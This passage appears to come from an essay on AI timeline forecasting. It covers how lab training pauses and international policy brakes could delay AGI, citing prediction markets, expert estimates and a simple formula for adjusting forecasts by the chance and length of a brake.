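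Company pauses show a clearer change. In mid-2025, the 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance of a safety pause in all training above some size before 2026. A pause of any length would count, according to Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, where the price was 12%. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 nearly met those terms, but came less than nine months after the deadline. By October 10, traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining in November. Short voluntary halts therefore seem to have become more likely as AI improved, but this is much weaker evidence about binding ones.

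Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. He thinks a deal would have only a 15% chance of success if the United States sought one now. The higher figure allows for growing alarm, a disaster and a different American government, but it also covers many years after AGI. If his medians put the point of no return around 2044, a steady chance of just under 3% a year would add up to 40% by then, with only about half of that coming before AGI in 2034.

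Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, expect the chance of a policy brake to jump after a disaster. They told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty won't happen because the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect a deadly AI incident to make Trump negotiate directly with Xi, but say the technology to verify China's compliance doesn't yet exist.

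A forecaster who agrees with them should estimate the chances of a disaster and of a response separately. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a warning shot as frightening as September 11 before the point of no return. If a pause had a 70% chance after such an event and a 10% chance without one (both numbers are made up), the overall chance of a pause would be 40%, the same as his estimate. The forecast should then change a lot after a disaster and fall slowly if none comes.

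### What to report separately

Two forecasters can both name 2032 for different reasons. One may expect no brake at all, while the other expects AGI in 2028 without a brake and adds four years of delay. To make the difference visible, let F(t) be the chance of AGI by date t without new brakes, b the chance that a brake arrives in time, and L the delay it causes. If brakes are equally likely whether progress is fast or slow, the overall chance is

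(1 − b)F(t) + bF(t − L).

Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimates that, without slowdowns, the Automated Coder has a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. With a 53% chance of a five-year delay, those figures fall to 28% and 69%.

A brake is probably not equally likely under fast and slow progress, as assumed above. Alexander thinks pauses are likelier when AGI takes longer, because there is more time for warnings. If the chance of a brake is only 30% in the cases where the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive by 2030, the first figure falls to 42% instead of 28%. Forecasters should therefore give the chance of a brake separately for fast and slow progress, along with F and L.

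They should also say which step of the seven-step scale they mean, how long the brake would take to start and how long it would last. The date when AI does most jobs needs its own estimate, because rules can delay it without delaying AGI. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute made a start on this in a workshop that combined several scenarios for 2030 with policy forecasts to find which policies would reduce the risk most.
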